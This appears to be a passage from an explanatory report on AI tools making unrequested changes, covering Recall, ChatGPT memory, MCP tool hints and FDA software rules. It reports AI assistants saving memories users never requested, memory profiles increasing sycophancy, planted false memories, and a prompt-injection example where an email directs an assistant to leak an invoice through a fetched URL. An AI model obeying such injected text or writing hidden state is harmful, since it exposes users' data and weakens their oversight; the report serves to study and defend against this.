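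Some of these gains don't require background inference. Taking a snapshot needs no AI model, so a program could save snapshots all day and analyse them when the person presses "Index today". The analysis would take 48 minutes on the same assumptions. But this would do little for privacy, since an archive of everything on the screen is sensitive even if no model has analysed it. For Recall, the condition on writes matters more than the ban on background inference, and whether Recall meets that condition depends on what the person agreed to when turning it on.

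### Does one opt-in count as a request?

Microsoft's answer is that "the choice to enable saving snapshots is solely yours". It asks for permission during setup, and an employer's IT department can switch snapshots off but can't switch them on for an employee. This is a much better basis for consent than the original plan, under which Recall would have been on by default.

Still, permitting a tool to run is different from asking it to do a particular task. People who turn Recall on can't know what will be on their screens months later. On the assumptions above, turning it on once permits 5,760 snapshots every working day, with no end date. Recall also stores material from people who never turned it on. Kaspersky's *Should you disable Microsoft Recall in 2025?* (2025) points out that if one person in a conversation uses Recall, it stores even photos that the other person sent for one-time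 viewing.

A single opt-in should therefore count as authorisation but not as invocation, so Recall's indexing fails the condition on human invocation as well as the one on background inference. The snapshots are harder to classify. The owner asked for them as a group, so they are not hidden changes like an unannounced memory note, but nobody confirmed the snapshot that contains a friend's photo. A strict inspector would fail them because the condition on writes covers every write.

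Standing consent can be reasonable. A smoke alarm, for example, would be impractical if someone had to press a button each time it tested the air. But a product that relies on standing consent shouldn't advertise that it runs only when a person asks.

Developers can make standing consent more like a request by narrowing it. A student who presses "Record this lecture" agrees to one specific task, and the recording stops when the lecture ends. Live captions for one video work the same way. Chrome's activeTab permission sets a similar limit for extensions. It gives an extension access to a page only after the person invokes the extension there, and the access ends when the person moves to another site. An AI assistant with only this permission could still summarise a page on request, but it couldn't read a page of search results to add an unrequested answer.

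Microsoft has also tested Context Vault, an experimental app that saves only the pages, files, screenshots and recordings a person chooses, and lets them search the collection with AI (Huculak, 2026, *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*). Microsoft has not confirmed a release. Because people choose what to save each time, the app comes much closer than Recall to running only when asked, but they must remember to save whatever they may want later.

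Context Vault is not necessarily more private than Recall, however. The version under test can use AI models in the cloud, and it could let outside tools such as Anthropic's Claude read what a person has saved. Recall runs without being asked but keeps its snapshots on the computer. Someone choosing between them would have to decide whether it matters more that the tool runs only when asked or that the data stays on the computer.

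## ChatGPT's memory: changes the user did not ask for

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, normally answers only when someone types a message, so it runs unasked far less often than Recall does. But it can save facts about its users without being asked, and those facts can change its answers weeks later.

Because the language model keeps nothing between calls, ChatGPT's memory must be text that the scaffold stores somewhere and adds to a later input. In simplified form, the model might receive this:

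```
[standing instructions from OpenAI]
[notes about the user: allergic to peanuts, lives in Leeds]
[the conversation so far]
[the new message: "Where should I eat tonight?"]
```

The user may have typed only the last line.

### From a list of notes to a background process

ChatGPT's first memory feature, saved memories, appeared in April 2024. According to OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, it wrote entries only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore. Each entry comes from a call to a tool named "bio", which adds a sentence to a list the user can open.

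In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past chats as well. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once mentioned liking Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. To support the use of past chats, OpenAI introduced a background process it calls "dreaming", which goes through old chats and writes memories from them.

The June 2026 version relies mainly on dreaming, which continually updates a broad summary of the user. For example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. Depending on the plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on uploaded files and a connected Gmail account. Some users can still switch back to the older list.

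A saved memory that nobody requested breaks the condition on writes. Dreaming also breaks the conditions on human invocation and background inference, assuming that a language model does the summarising. A user who leaves memory on has authorised this process but, as with Recall, has not requested each run.

The background work does improve the answers. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports OpenAI's own test scores for 2025 and 2026. Factual recall rose from 67.9 to 82.8 per cent, adherence to preferences from 55.3 to 71.3 per cent, and accuracy over time from 52.2 to 75.1 per cent. The new system still scores well below 100 per cent on preferences, which matters little for hotel recommendations but could matter a lot if the user has an allergy.

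### An allergy and a restaurant

Suppose a user with the newer memory switched on mentions a peanut allergy in March and asks for a restaurant in April.

| Time | What happens | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 12:10 | The user asks for a satay recipe without peanuts and adds "I'm allergic" | Their own message |
| 12:11 | The model writes the recipe | The recipe |
| Some time later | **The background process reads the chat and adds the allergy to memory** | **Nothing, unless they open the memory summary** |
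| 14 April, 18:30 | The user asks for somewhere to eat near the station | Their own message |
| 18:30 | The scaffold adds the allergy to the model's input, and the model requests a search for peanut-free restaurants | At most, signs of a search |
| 18:31 | The model recommends three restaurants and leaves out the Thai one next to the station | Three restaurants, and perhaps a link to the March chat |

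Everything that happened before the third row was visible on the screen, but the change in that row was not. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, describes several ways to look up a memory afterwards but no notice when one is saved. It also gives dietary preferences in a restaurant search as an ordinary use of memory, so the April answer would be how OpenAI intends the product to work.

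This user would probably welcome the result. But suppose the satay was for a guest, and the message in March was "she's allergic". If the process recorded the allergy as the user's, ChatGPT could leave out good restaurants for months, and the user would have no reason to notice. *Hidden in Memory*, a paper from ICML 2026, found that outside content can also plant false memories in an assistant.

The opposite error is more dangerous. A user who has seen ChatGPT account for the allergy several times may stop mentioning it and then get a recommendation that ignores it. OpenAI advises people to use saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always take into account. If the user had typed "remember that I'm allergic to peanuts" in March, the entry would have met the condition on writes, and the answer in April could have been the same.

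### What the user can inspect and delete

The memory summary lets a user read and correct the main points, but OpenAI says it may omit details. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced a second control, Sources, which can appear below an answer and list the chats, memories, files or emails that contributed to it. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) describes Sources as showing "some of the context" behind an answer, and OpenAI warns that it may not show every factor. A user who finds the allergy there learns that it affected the answer, but not which restaurants ChatGPT would have listed without it.

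To remove the information about the allergy completely, the user has to delete the memory, the chat from March, and any uploaded file that mentions the allergy, and disconnect any app that contains it. Telling ChatGPT "Don't mention this again" only reduces later references and doesn't delete anything. Turning memory off leaves the old chats in place, so if the user turns it on again, ChatGPT may recreate the memory from the March chat.

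Temporary chats are a simpler way to avoid new memories. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says they don't create or update memories unless the user saves the chat, which turns it into a regular one. Users can now choose whether temporary chats draw on existing memories. OpenAI's original announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, said that they "won't use memory", but by 29 August 2026 Notebookcheck had found a menu with two options, Personalized and Unpersonalized. A personalised temporary chat adds nothing to memory, but existing memories could still lead it to leave out the Thai restaurant.

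### What 2,050 real memories contained

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined how often ChatGPT saves memories that users did not request. It analysed data from 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, recruited through the research platform Prolific. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The participants obtained their ChatGPT histories under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated them.

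The researchers searched these histories for messages from the bio tool that confirmed an update, and traced each one to the user message before it. They found 2,050 memory entries belonging to 65 people. In conversations with at least one entry, about one in eleven user messages had triggered an entry.

To identify requests, the researchers looked for terms such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory" in the user's message. Only 84 messages, or 4 per cent, contained one. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96 per cent of memories without being asked.

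That figure is probably somewhat too high. A keyword search misses requests that don't use the keywords, such as "from now on, call me Sam". The terms listed in the paper are also all English, while 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. Even if the search had missed three requests for every one it found, though, 84 per cent of the entries would have been unrequested.

Dash and colleagues then had GPT-4o classify the contents:

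| Content | Share of entries | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data as the GDPR defines it | 28% | 91% |
| Special-category data, such as health or religion | 7% | 54% |
| Psychological information | 52% | 97% |

Health was the most common kind of special-category data, and 35 per cent of participants had some in memory. At the time, OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information proactively. OpenAI now warns on its help page that such information can appear in memory if the user shares it. In its healthcare product, OpenAI disables the newer memory by default and tells staff not to enter patients' health information when using that memory.

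The shares of personal data are rough estimates. When two of the researchers classified 100 entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88 per cent of the time but with GPT-4o only 74 per cent of the time. Much of the "psychological information" was less intimate than the label suggests. Nearly three-quarters of those entries contained a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. Others were clearly intimate, such as a note that a user felt lonely despite having friends and family.

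GPT-4o rated 77 per cent of entries as stated or paraphrased from what users had typed, 14 per cent as logical inferences, and 9 per cent as weakly supported or unsupported. Some entries received low ratings only because GPT-4o could not access files that the user had uploaded. Others had little basis in what the user had typed. For example, when one person asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana."

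Confirming each entry would have been a small burden for most of these users. The 65 users had about 32 entries each over at least 90 days of use, so a "Save this?" prompt would have appeared at most about once every three days on average. OpenAI could have met the condition on writes by adding that prompt. It would be harder now, because a process that keeps rewriting a summary doesn't produce separate entries for a user to approve, and it may not leave any for researchers to count.

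Users can also reveal less in their messages. Dash and colleagues trained models to reword messages so that they no longer describe the sender. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a question about strategies for quitting. In a small test with 36 messages, the researchers judged that about nine in ten reworded versions got an equally useful answer. The user in March could have asked only for a satay recipe without peanuts.

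### Memory and agreement

A stored profile can affect answers in ways unrelated to any particular fact in it. Several studies have measured whether it makes models more sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the user.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks. They then gave five models ten descriptions of personal conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?". The descriptions came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it neither said nor suggested that the poster was wrong.

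The researchers compared answers without any context to answers that followed either a student's full conversation or a short memory profile distilled from it:

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the conversation | Change with the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

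The short profile had a much larger effect than the conversation it came from. One likely reason is that the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information itself. But GPT 5.1 showed no significant change in sycophancy with either the profile or the conversation, and Llama 4 Scout became more sycophantic with the conversation but not with the profile.

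In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect in a larger experiment. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to get a model to agree, each from an invented person, and counted agreement as a failure only where the message called for correction or doubt. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the invented person directly before the message raised the failure rate by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

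In the control conditions, a profile of a different person made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced the failures. So the increase in failures came from information about the right person, not simply from a longer input. The increase was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

Neither experiment tested ChatGPT's own memory, which selects and words its notes differently. Now that temporary chats can be personalised or unpersonalised, users can test its effect themselves by asking the same question several times in each kind and comparing the answers. Neither kind writes to memory, so the test doesn't change it. The unpersonalised option also leaves out custom instructions and plugins, so users who have these need to switch them off first to isolate the effect of memory.

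### Five kinds of state

State is anything a system keeps that can affect what happens later. Memory is one kind of state, and a strict rule against implicit changes has to cover the others too.

| Kind of state | What lasts | Can the user verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | The messages, until the user deletes the chat | Mostly, though the screen doesn't show everything the scaffold adds |
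| Saved memory | Separate entries or a summary | Partly, because the summary can omit details |
| Provider logs | Copies of temporary chats and deleted saved memories, for up to 30 days | No |
| Training data | Chats that OpenAI uses to improve its models | Only the setting, not what OpenAI does with the data |
| The user's files | Documents on the computer or in ChatGPT's Library | Yes, by opening them or comparing copies |

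Users can most easily check their own files for changes. If an assistant was supposed only to read a contract, the user can find any edit by comparing the file with an earlier copy. Uploads are easier to forget because ChatGPT can save them separately from the conversation. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says that deleting a chat doesn't delete a file saved this way.

Users must rely on OpenAI's own statements about the logs it keeps. The company says it schedules deleted chats for permanent deletion within 30 days, but security or legal obligations can require it to keep them longer. Users can request an export of their data, as the participants in the memory study did. An export can prove that OpenAI holds certain data, but can't rule out that it holds more. Asking trick questions, the method that revealed stored profiles in some browser extensions, has the same limitation.

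Training changes the model itself. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains that personal accounts, unlike business accounts, share their chats for training by default. Users can opt out, but if they then click thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, which few people would expect. Deleting a chat doesn't undo its effect on a model already trained on it.

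OpenAI also keeps one kind of note that users can't switch off. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes when a chat suggests a risk of suicide or violence. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, separately from ordinary memory, and uses them only when a serious concern arises in a later chat. Its help pages don't describe any way for users to read or correct them.

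This is probably the strongest case for a change that nobody requested. A person might reveal an intention to hurt someone in one chat and ask an innocent-looking question in the next. In OpenAI's tests spanning several conversations, the summaries and related training improved safe responses by 52 per cent where someone might harm others, and by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm. A tool that strictly meets the condition on writes can't offer this protection between chats, though it could still react to warning signs within one conversation.

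### What "stateless" can promise

Engineers call a system stateless if it treats each request as though no earlier one had happened. A provider can meet this standard for its scaffold if the code builds each input only from fixed instructions and the current conversation, and saves nothing for later inputs. An inspector who can read the code can check both conditions. An unpersonalised temporary chat comes close to meeting them, but safety summaries can still affect it.

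The promise also depends on the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, staying fixed. They usually do, but *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes newer designs, such as Titans, that update some of their parameters while in use. If a provider kept those updates between requests, the system would have a memory even if its scaffold stored no notes, and the user would have no text to read or delete.

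Keeping a scaffold stateless and its model fixed does not control what people do with the output. *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful* (Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi, 2026) shows that models can carry information forward through their own outputs when those outputs later return as input. Anyone who pastes yesterday's answer into today's chat makes this possible.

"Stateless" describes only what carries over between requests, so a stateless tool isn't necessarily private or harmless. A provider can keep a copy of every request and train on it without showing one chat's contents to the next, and a stateless model call can still lead the scaffold to send an email or overwrite a file. A tool with state can also meet the condition on writes, as a notebook does if it saves only what its user dictates.

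A provider would tell users more by naming each kind of state than by using a single word. For an unpersonalised temporary chat, an accurate notice might read: "This chat does not use or change your memory. We may keep a copy for up to 30 days. We will not train on it unless you save it. Notes from earlier chats may still affect answers where we see a serious risk of harm." Users can test the first sentence to some extent, but they have to trust OpenAI on the rest.

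## Labelling tools as read-only, and checking the labels

Just as companies write notices about what their own chat products store, developers label individual tools so that a program can run the read-only ones freely and ask the person before running the others. Accurate labels would make it much easier to build an assistant that meets the condition on writes. The web has had a similar labelling rule for decades, and in 2005 a Google product that relied on it deleted people's data.

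### What "safe" means on the web

Browsers and web servers communicate through a protocol called HTTP. Every HTTP request has a method, a word that indicates its purpose. GET fetches a page, POST submits something such as a form, and DELETE removes something. The current standard, RFC 9110, classes GET and a few other methods as safe, which means they are essentially read-only, and the browser doesn't request or expect any change on the server. In June 2026, *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) defined a new safe method for sending a server some content to process.

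A safe request can still change something. Most servers log every request, and the log can fill the disk. Clicking an advertisement can send a safe request that also charges the advertiser. The standard allows both because a method's safety depends on what the client asked for. The client didn't ask for the log entry or the charge, so it isn't accountable for them.

The condition on writes is stricter than HTTP's rule for "safe" requests. Taken literally, almost every website would fail it, because websites keep logs that users didn't ask for. HTTP's rule is more practical, but it allows records kept for advertising as well as those kept for finding faults. A product that promises no implicit state change therefore can't rely on HTTP's definition of "safe".

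The rule exists mainly for automatic software. A search engine's crawler follows millions of links without anyone clicking them, and a browser can load a page before the person asks for it. Both can do this without asking permission as long as every GET request is harmless.

### Google Web Accelerator

On 4 May 2005, Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, which made browsing faster by fetching the pages behind links in advance. Within two days, people who used Backpack, an online organiser made by the Chicago company 37signals, reported that their pages were disappearing. The company's blog post, Signal v. Noise's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), explained the cause:

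1. Backpack used ordinary links for some actions, such as "delete this", and following a link sends a GET request.
2. When a person clicked such a link, a script in the page could ask whether they were sure.
3. Web Accelerator requested the link's address without a click, so the script never ran.
4. The server received a GET request from a logged-in user and carried out the deletion.

A password gave no protection, because the program ran on the user's own computer and fetched the links on pages the user had already logged in to see.

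Google had tried to avoid such links. Marissa Mayer, then its director of consumer web products, told Hicks (2005, *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security*) that the program skipped addresses containing a question mark, which sites usually include in links that perform a function. She accepted that this assumption might be wrong. Jason Fried, the president of 37signals, conceded that deletions should technically use buttons, but said many sites depart from the standards.

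Readers of the blog argued about who was to blame. Ryan Tomayko blamed sites that delete data on a GET request, because they break the rule. David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals replied that the standard at the time specified only that GET "SHOULD NOT" do this, and that many developers had thought a login page justified an exception. "Having a standard is not an excuse for not looking out the windows," he wrote. The current standard is stricter and requires a site's owner to disable an unsafe action when the request uses a safe method.

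Tomayko was right about the rule, but Google could have checked how often sites broke it before letting a program follow links without being asked. The confirmation was also in the wrong place, because a script in the page can stop only people who click. A check on the server would have stopped the accelerator too.

### Four hints for AI tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a standard for connecting language models to tools. A server offers the tools, and a host, such as a chat app or a code editor, gives their names and descriptions to the model. The model chooses a tool from these descriptions, without access to the tool's code, and the host forwards the call to the server.

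Since March 2025, a server has been able to attach four optional hints to each tool. Model Context Protocol's blog gives their defaults and an example of how a host might use each:

| Hint | What "true" means | If the hint is missing | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing in its environment | False | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may delete or overwrite, not only add | True | Show a warning |
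| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems | True | Check the results for hostile content |

Setting a price to £10, for example, is idempotent, unlike paying an invoice. The defaults are the most cautious settings, so a host that follows them treats an unlabelled tool as one that might destroy something.

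Each hint applies to a whole tool, so the developer has to label the tool for the worst case. For example, a tool that runs any database command can count rows in one call and delete them in the next. A Model Context Protocol interest group is considering whether to let hints change between calls.

The server's developer writes the hints, and the protocol doesn't check them. A tool marked as read-only can still delete files. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore requires clients (the part of a host that talks to servers) to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* documentation adds that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on hints from an untrusted server.

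People most need to know which tools are harmless when they install an unfamiliar server, but that is when the host should ignore the hints. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. The protocol's designers let each client decide how much weight to give the hints. According to the blog, most clients treat installing a server as a sign that the person trusts it.

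The blog sensibly proposes that if a new hint is valuable only when it is true, it should be a contract that some other part of the system enforces. By that test, `readOnlyHint` is a poor reason to skip a confirmation, though the blog lists skipping confirmations as the hint's main use.

### What host programs do with the hints

In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how 41 open-source hosts and developer kits handle an ordinary tool call. The specification says that a person should always be able to refuse a call. By default, 32 of the 41 had no approval step. Seven asked for approval first, including VS Code, which skips this step for tools marked read-only. OpenAI's Codex CLI used the tool's labels to decide whether to ask, and one program left the decision to an AI classifier. In all but these last two, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing.

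A false read-only label can therefore remove a safeguard in VS Code or Codex CLI, but most hosts have no such safeguard. Server developers don't always know this. One server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default because its developer expects the host to ask the user. A database server in the official registry asks for confirmation before deleting a database, but deletes it anyway if the host can't pass the question to the user. As in 2005, the developers on each side relied on the other to prevent the damage.

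Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if every host asked before using any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive. They paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 applications. The share of pairs in which the tool ran without approval would fall from 60.7 to 5.4 per cent. But hosts would also ask needlessly more often. Among tools that had looked destructive but were not, the share of pairs in which the host asked would rise from 32.5 to 82.6 per cent.

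### A census of 98,291 tools

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) has data on how many developers use the labels. In July 2026, the researchers asked every remote server in the official MCP registry for its list of tools. About half of the 9,234 servers returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291. The researchers recorded the hints but didn't run any of the tools.

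One publisher, pipeworx-io, supplied 45 per cent of these tools, all with all four hints set. Leaving it out changes the picture:

| Share of tools | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| `destructiveHint` set, either way | 65.8% | About 38% |
| `destructiveHint` set on a tool not marked read-only | 12.9% | 11.7% |
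| Marked as destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The 38 per cent follows from the other figures. The share for each of the other three hints must be between 61.7 and 74.0 per cent, or between 30.3 and 52.8 per cent without the publisher, because every tool with all four hints has those three.

Popular servers may use hints even less. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,856 tools from 100 well-known GitHub projects and found annotations on only 325 (17.5 per cent).

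Even when a hint is present, it may give little information about the tool. The largest publisher used one template, which marks a tool as read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open to outside systems. 39.9 per cent of all tools have that combination, but only 7.3 per cent do when this publisher's tools are excluded. A template can be accurate, since a company may well offer thousands of search tools that behave alike, but the label alone doesn't show whether anybody considered the particular tool. By definition, `destructiveHint` also has no meaning for a read-only tool, yet 52.8 per cent of all tools are marked read-only and have that hint as well.

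### Comparing descriptions with code

The census recorded what servers declare without checking whether it is true. Checking requires reading the code, as does searching for hidden loops. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, automated this for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. They could compare the description with the code for 17,030 tools; the other 2,170 had no description.

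The program DCIChecker first collects the function behind each tool, the project's own functions that it calls (up to three levels down), and any sensitive operations such as network requests. It then asks a language model whether the tool's description matches the code and, separately, whether the two conflict. If the answers contradict each other, a third call compares the reasons and decides.

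Both questions are necessary because a model's answer depends on the wording. In 400 results that the researchers checked by hand, asking only whether the texts matched found 47 per cent of the real mismatches. Asking only whether they conflicted found all of them, but more than a fifth of the alarms were false. Using both questions and the deciding call, the program found 97 per cent of the mismatches, and 96 per cent of its alarms were correct.

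The 97 per cent is too high for the whole collection because half of the hand-checked tools were ones DCIChecker had flagged, whereas it passed 15,123 of all 17,030 tools. Of the 200 passed tools in the sample, it had wrongly passed 5, or 2.5 per cent. At that rate, it missed about 380 mismatches across the collection and found roughly 83 per cent of the total. This estimate is rough because it rests on only five errors, but it suggests the published count is somewhat low.

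DCIChecker found mismatches in 1,907 tools, which is 9.93 per cent of the 19,200 and 11.2 per cent of those it could compare. They were concentrated in a minority of servers: 183 servers contained 60 per cent of them. The commonest fault was a description that promised more than the code could do. About a quarter of the cases, or some 470 tools, were mainly undeclared side effects, and others combined a side effect with a false description. Some examples:

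- A tool that saves generated code to a file also changes the file's permissions.
- A tool that converts a "local" PDF uploads the file to an outside service.
- A tool that repeats a message adds a secret key from the server's settings to its reply.
- A tool that places orders on a financial exchange promises to ask for approval, then submits the order directly.

The paper also gives an example of the problem: a weather tool that saves the city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query for analytics. Saving the city is an unrequested write, like ChatGPT's automatic memories, but the code that does it belongs to a developer the user may never have heard of.

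These figures concern descriptions in ordinary language, so they don't show how many read-only hints are false. The 5.4 per cent left over in Yao and colleagues' calculation is a closer measure, because it consists of destructive tools labelled read-only or non-destructive. Adding tools that their search program had missed raised the figure to at least 10.6 per cent. Some of these labels may be defensible, because the researchers counted sending a message as destructive, while a developer could reasonably say that a message only adds something.

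### A read-only label and a read-only account

A label declares a limit, and a permission enforces one. Suppose a shop's employees can ask an assistant about sales. The assistant has one tool, `run_query`, which passes commands in SQL, the usual language for databases, to the shop's database. On Monday, an employee asks how many orders customers cancelled, and the model writes:

```
SELECT count(*) FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled';
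```

On Tuesday, the employee says "get rid of the cancelled orders", meaning that the next chart should leave them out. The model misunderstands:

```
DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled';
```

In one version of the assistant, the tool's developer has set `readOnlyHint` to true because the tool is for reports, but the code runs whatever SQL it receives. Because of the label, the host skips the confirmation, and the database deletes the orders. Shi, Zhang and colleagues found a real tool that was described as running queries "safely" on a salaries database but executed any command and saved the changes.

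In the other version, the tool has no label, but the shop's database administrator has given it an account with a single permission:

```
GRANT SELECT ON orders TO assistant;
```

The database now rejects Tuesday's command and returns an error. It would do the same if the label were false, the model had a worse misunderstanding, or the tool's developer had made a mistake.

| Question | Read-only label | Read-only account |
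|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit? | The tool's developer | The database's administrator |
| What happens to a `DELETE` command? | It runs, if the code allows it | The database refuses it |
| Does the limit survive a change in the tool's code? | Only if the new code also respects it | Yes |
| Can the tool save a copy of the results elsewhere? | Yes | Yes |
| How can an inspector check it? | By reading all the tool's code | By listing the account's permissions and trying a forbidden command on a test copy |

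The label guarantees nothing by itself. The account stops the tool from directly changing the `orders` table, provided that the tool has no other password for the same database. A `SELECT` command may still change the table indirectly by calling a function stored in the database, because some databases let a function run with its author's permissions. The administrator therefore has to check which functions the account can use.

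As an in-between solution, developers sometimes make the tool's own code reject any command that doesn't begin with `SELECT`. This is better than a label but easy to get wrong. Some systems accept several commands at once, so `SELECT 1; DELETE FROM orders;` would pass the filter.

The read-only account is also stricter than the condition on writes, which allows changes that the person requested. An employee who wants to delete an order can't do it through this tool. The shop could add a second tool with an account that can change orders, and have the host show the exact command for approval each time. This would add a few seconds to each deletion without slowing down ordinary questions.

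### Sending data out without changing anything

A read-only tool can still leak private text. A tool that fetches web pages may change nothing, but the address it requests can contain private text, which whoever runs the website can read in the server's log. Such a request still counts as safe under HTTP's definition.

The protocol's blog calls this danger the "lethal trifecta", programmer Simon Willison's term for combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. For example, an assistant might have one read-only tool for searching email and another for fetching web pages. Someone sends the user an email telling the assistant to find the latest invoice and fetch a web address with the invoice's contents in it. If the assistant complies, the invoice leaves the company even though both labels are accurate. A label on a single tool can't describe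 this risk because it comes from the combination of tools.

The specification recommends showing people a tool's input before the call, which would let an attentive user notice the invoice in the address. A firmer limit is a network rule that lets the tool's computer connect only to the database. The shop can also restrict what the account can read, for example by giving it order totals without customers' names. A traffic audit would reveal data leaving the user's computer, but not what a remote tool server then passes on.

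### Tools that change after a check

A check covers only the version of the tool that existed when the check was made. *Same Name, Different Server*, by Kraishan (2026), examined 8,900 servers with more than one version in the official registry. Between versions, 51.1 per cent changed the description, software packages or network addresses they advertised. In 370 servers (4.2 per cent), a remote address moved to a different host while the server's name in the registry stayed the same. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so a tool could lose its destructive label without the registry showing the change.

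*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, an August 2026 paper, followed a registry for 89 days and found much less change than Kraishan did. According to *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), only 8.6 per cent of the 19,099 servers in that study ever rewrote their descriptions, and the most active 5 per cent produced 61 per cent of all changes. This is compatible with Kraishan's result, because Kraishan counted more kinds of change, over almost a year, and only in servers that had published a second version. The 89-day study also found that rechecking only the servers that change often misses too many of the others.

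The tools change more than the registry entries suggest. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared early and later versions of a set of servers and found that developers had modified 32.5 per cent of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1 per cent.

For a tool that runs on the user's computer, a host can store a digital fingerprint of the approved code and refuse to run anything else. A remote tool is harder to check because the host never receives its code. *ProbeID* (2026) sent identical test inputs to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools began to give different responses, although each server's reported version number stayed the same. Different responses aren't necessarily harmful, but a host that checked only the version would have missed the changes. Even if a developer changed one of these tools, the shop's database would still block it from deleting an order as long as the account's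 permissions stayed the same.

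## Two legal tests of whether a human decides

The four properties ensure that a person asks for the work and agrees to any lasting change, but not that the person thinks about the answer. An employee can still delete a shop's orders by hand on the assistant's advice, even if the assistant's own account is read-only. A doctor could click a button, read one line of output and prescribe the drug listed there, and the log would still meet every condition. American rules on medical software and a European judgment on credit scores address this problem in different ways.

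### Software that a doctor can check

US law treats much of the software that helps to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. Its maker may then need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act exempted some software that advises health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the non-binding guidance now in force, explains the four criteria that exempt software must meet:

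1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

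These criteria do not depend on how a run starts. A program that searches patients' records overnight and reminds doctors about overdue cancer screening can be exempt, although it would fail two of the four conditions if a model produced the reminders. A tool that makes one model call when a doctor clicks a button is still a device if it analyses an X-ray.

Two example programs in the guidance show what the review criterion adds. Both give a doctor a ranked list of approved treatments, based on a database of clinical studies and the patient's diagnosis and demographics. Neither analyses images or signals, and both leave the doctor, who has the necessary training, enough time to assess the studies.

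| What the doctor gets | Chemotherapy list | Depression treatment list |
|---|---|---|
| The patient information the program used | Yes | Yes |
| Full reports of the studies | Yes | No |
| The studies that best match this patient | Yes | No |
| Warnings from the drugs' official labels | Yes | No |
| Status | Exempt | Device |

The same model could produce both lists. The developer of the depression program could probably make it exempt by adding the missing material, without changing any recommendations. The criterion therefore concerns the material presented with the output, which the four properties do not specify.

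At a public briefing in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the agency's Aneesh Deoras said that software using a language model may also meet the criterion if it lets the professional review the basis of its recommendations. This review doesn't require a true account of the model's internal computation, which perhaps nobody has, because a doctor who can open the cited study can check the recommendation against it.

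### What changed from the 2022 guidance

The FDA's 2022 guidance drew criticism for adding conditions arguably not in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency issued a revision on 6 January 2026 and a corrected text on 29 January. The four criteria come from the Act and stayed the same, but the agency changed how it interprets them.

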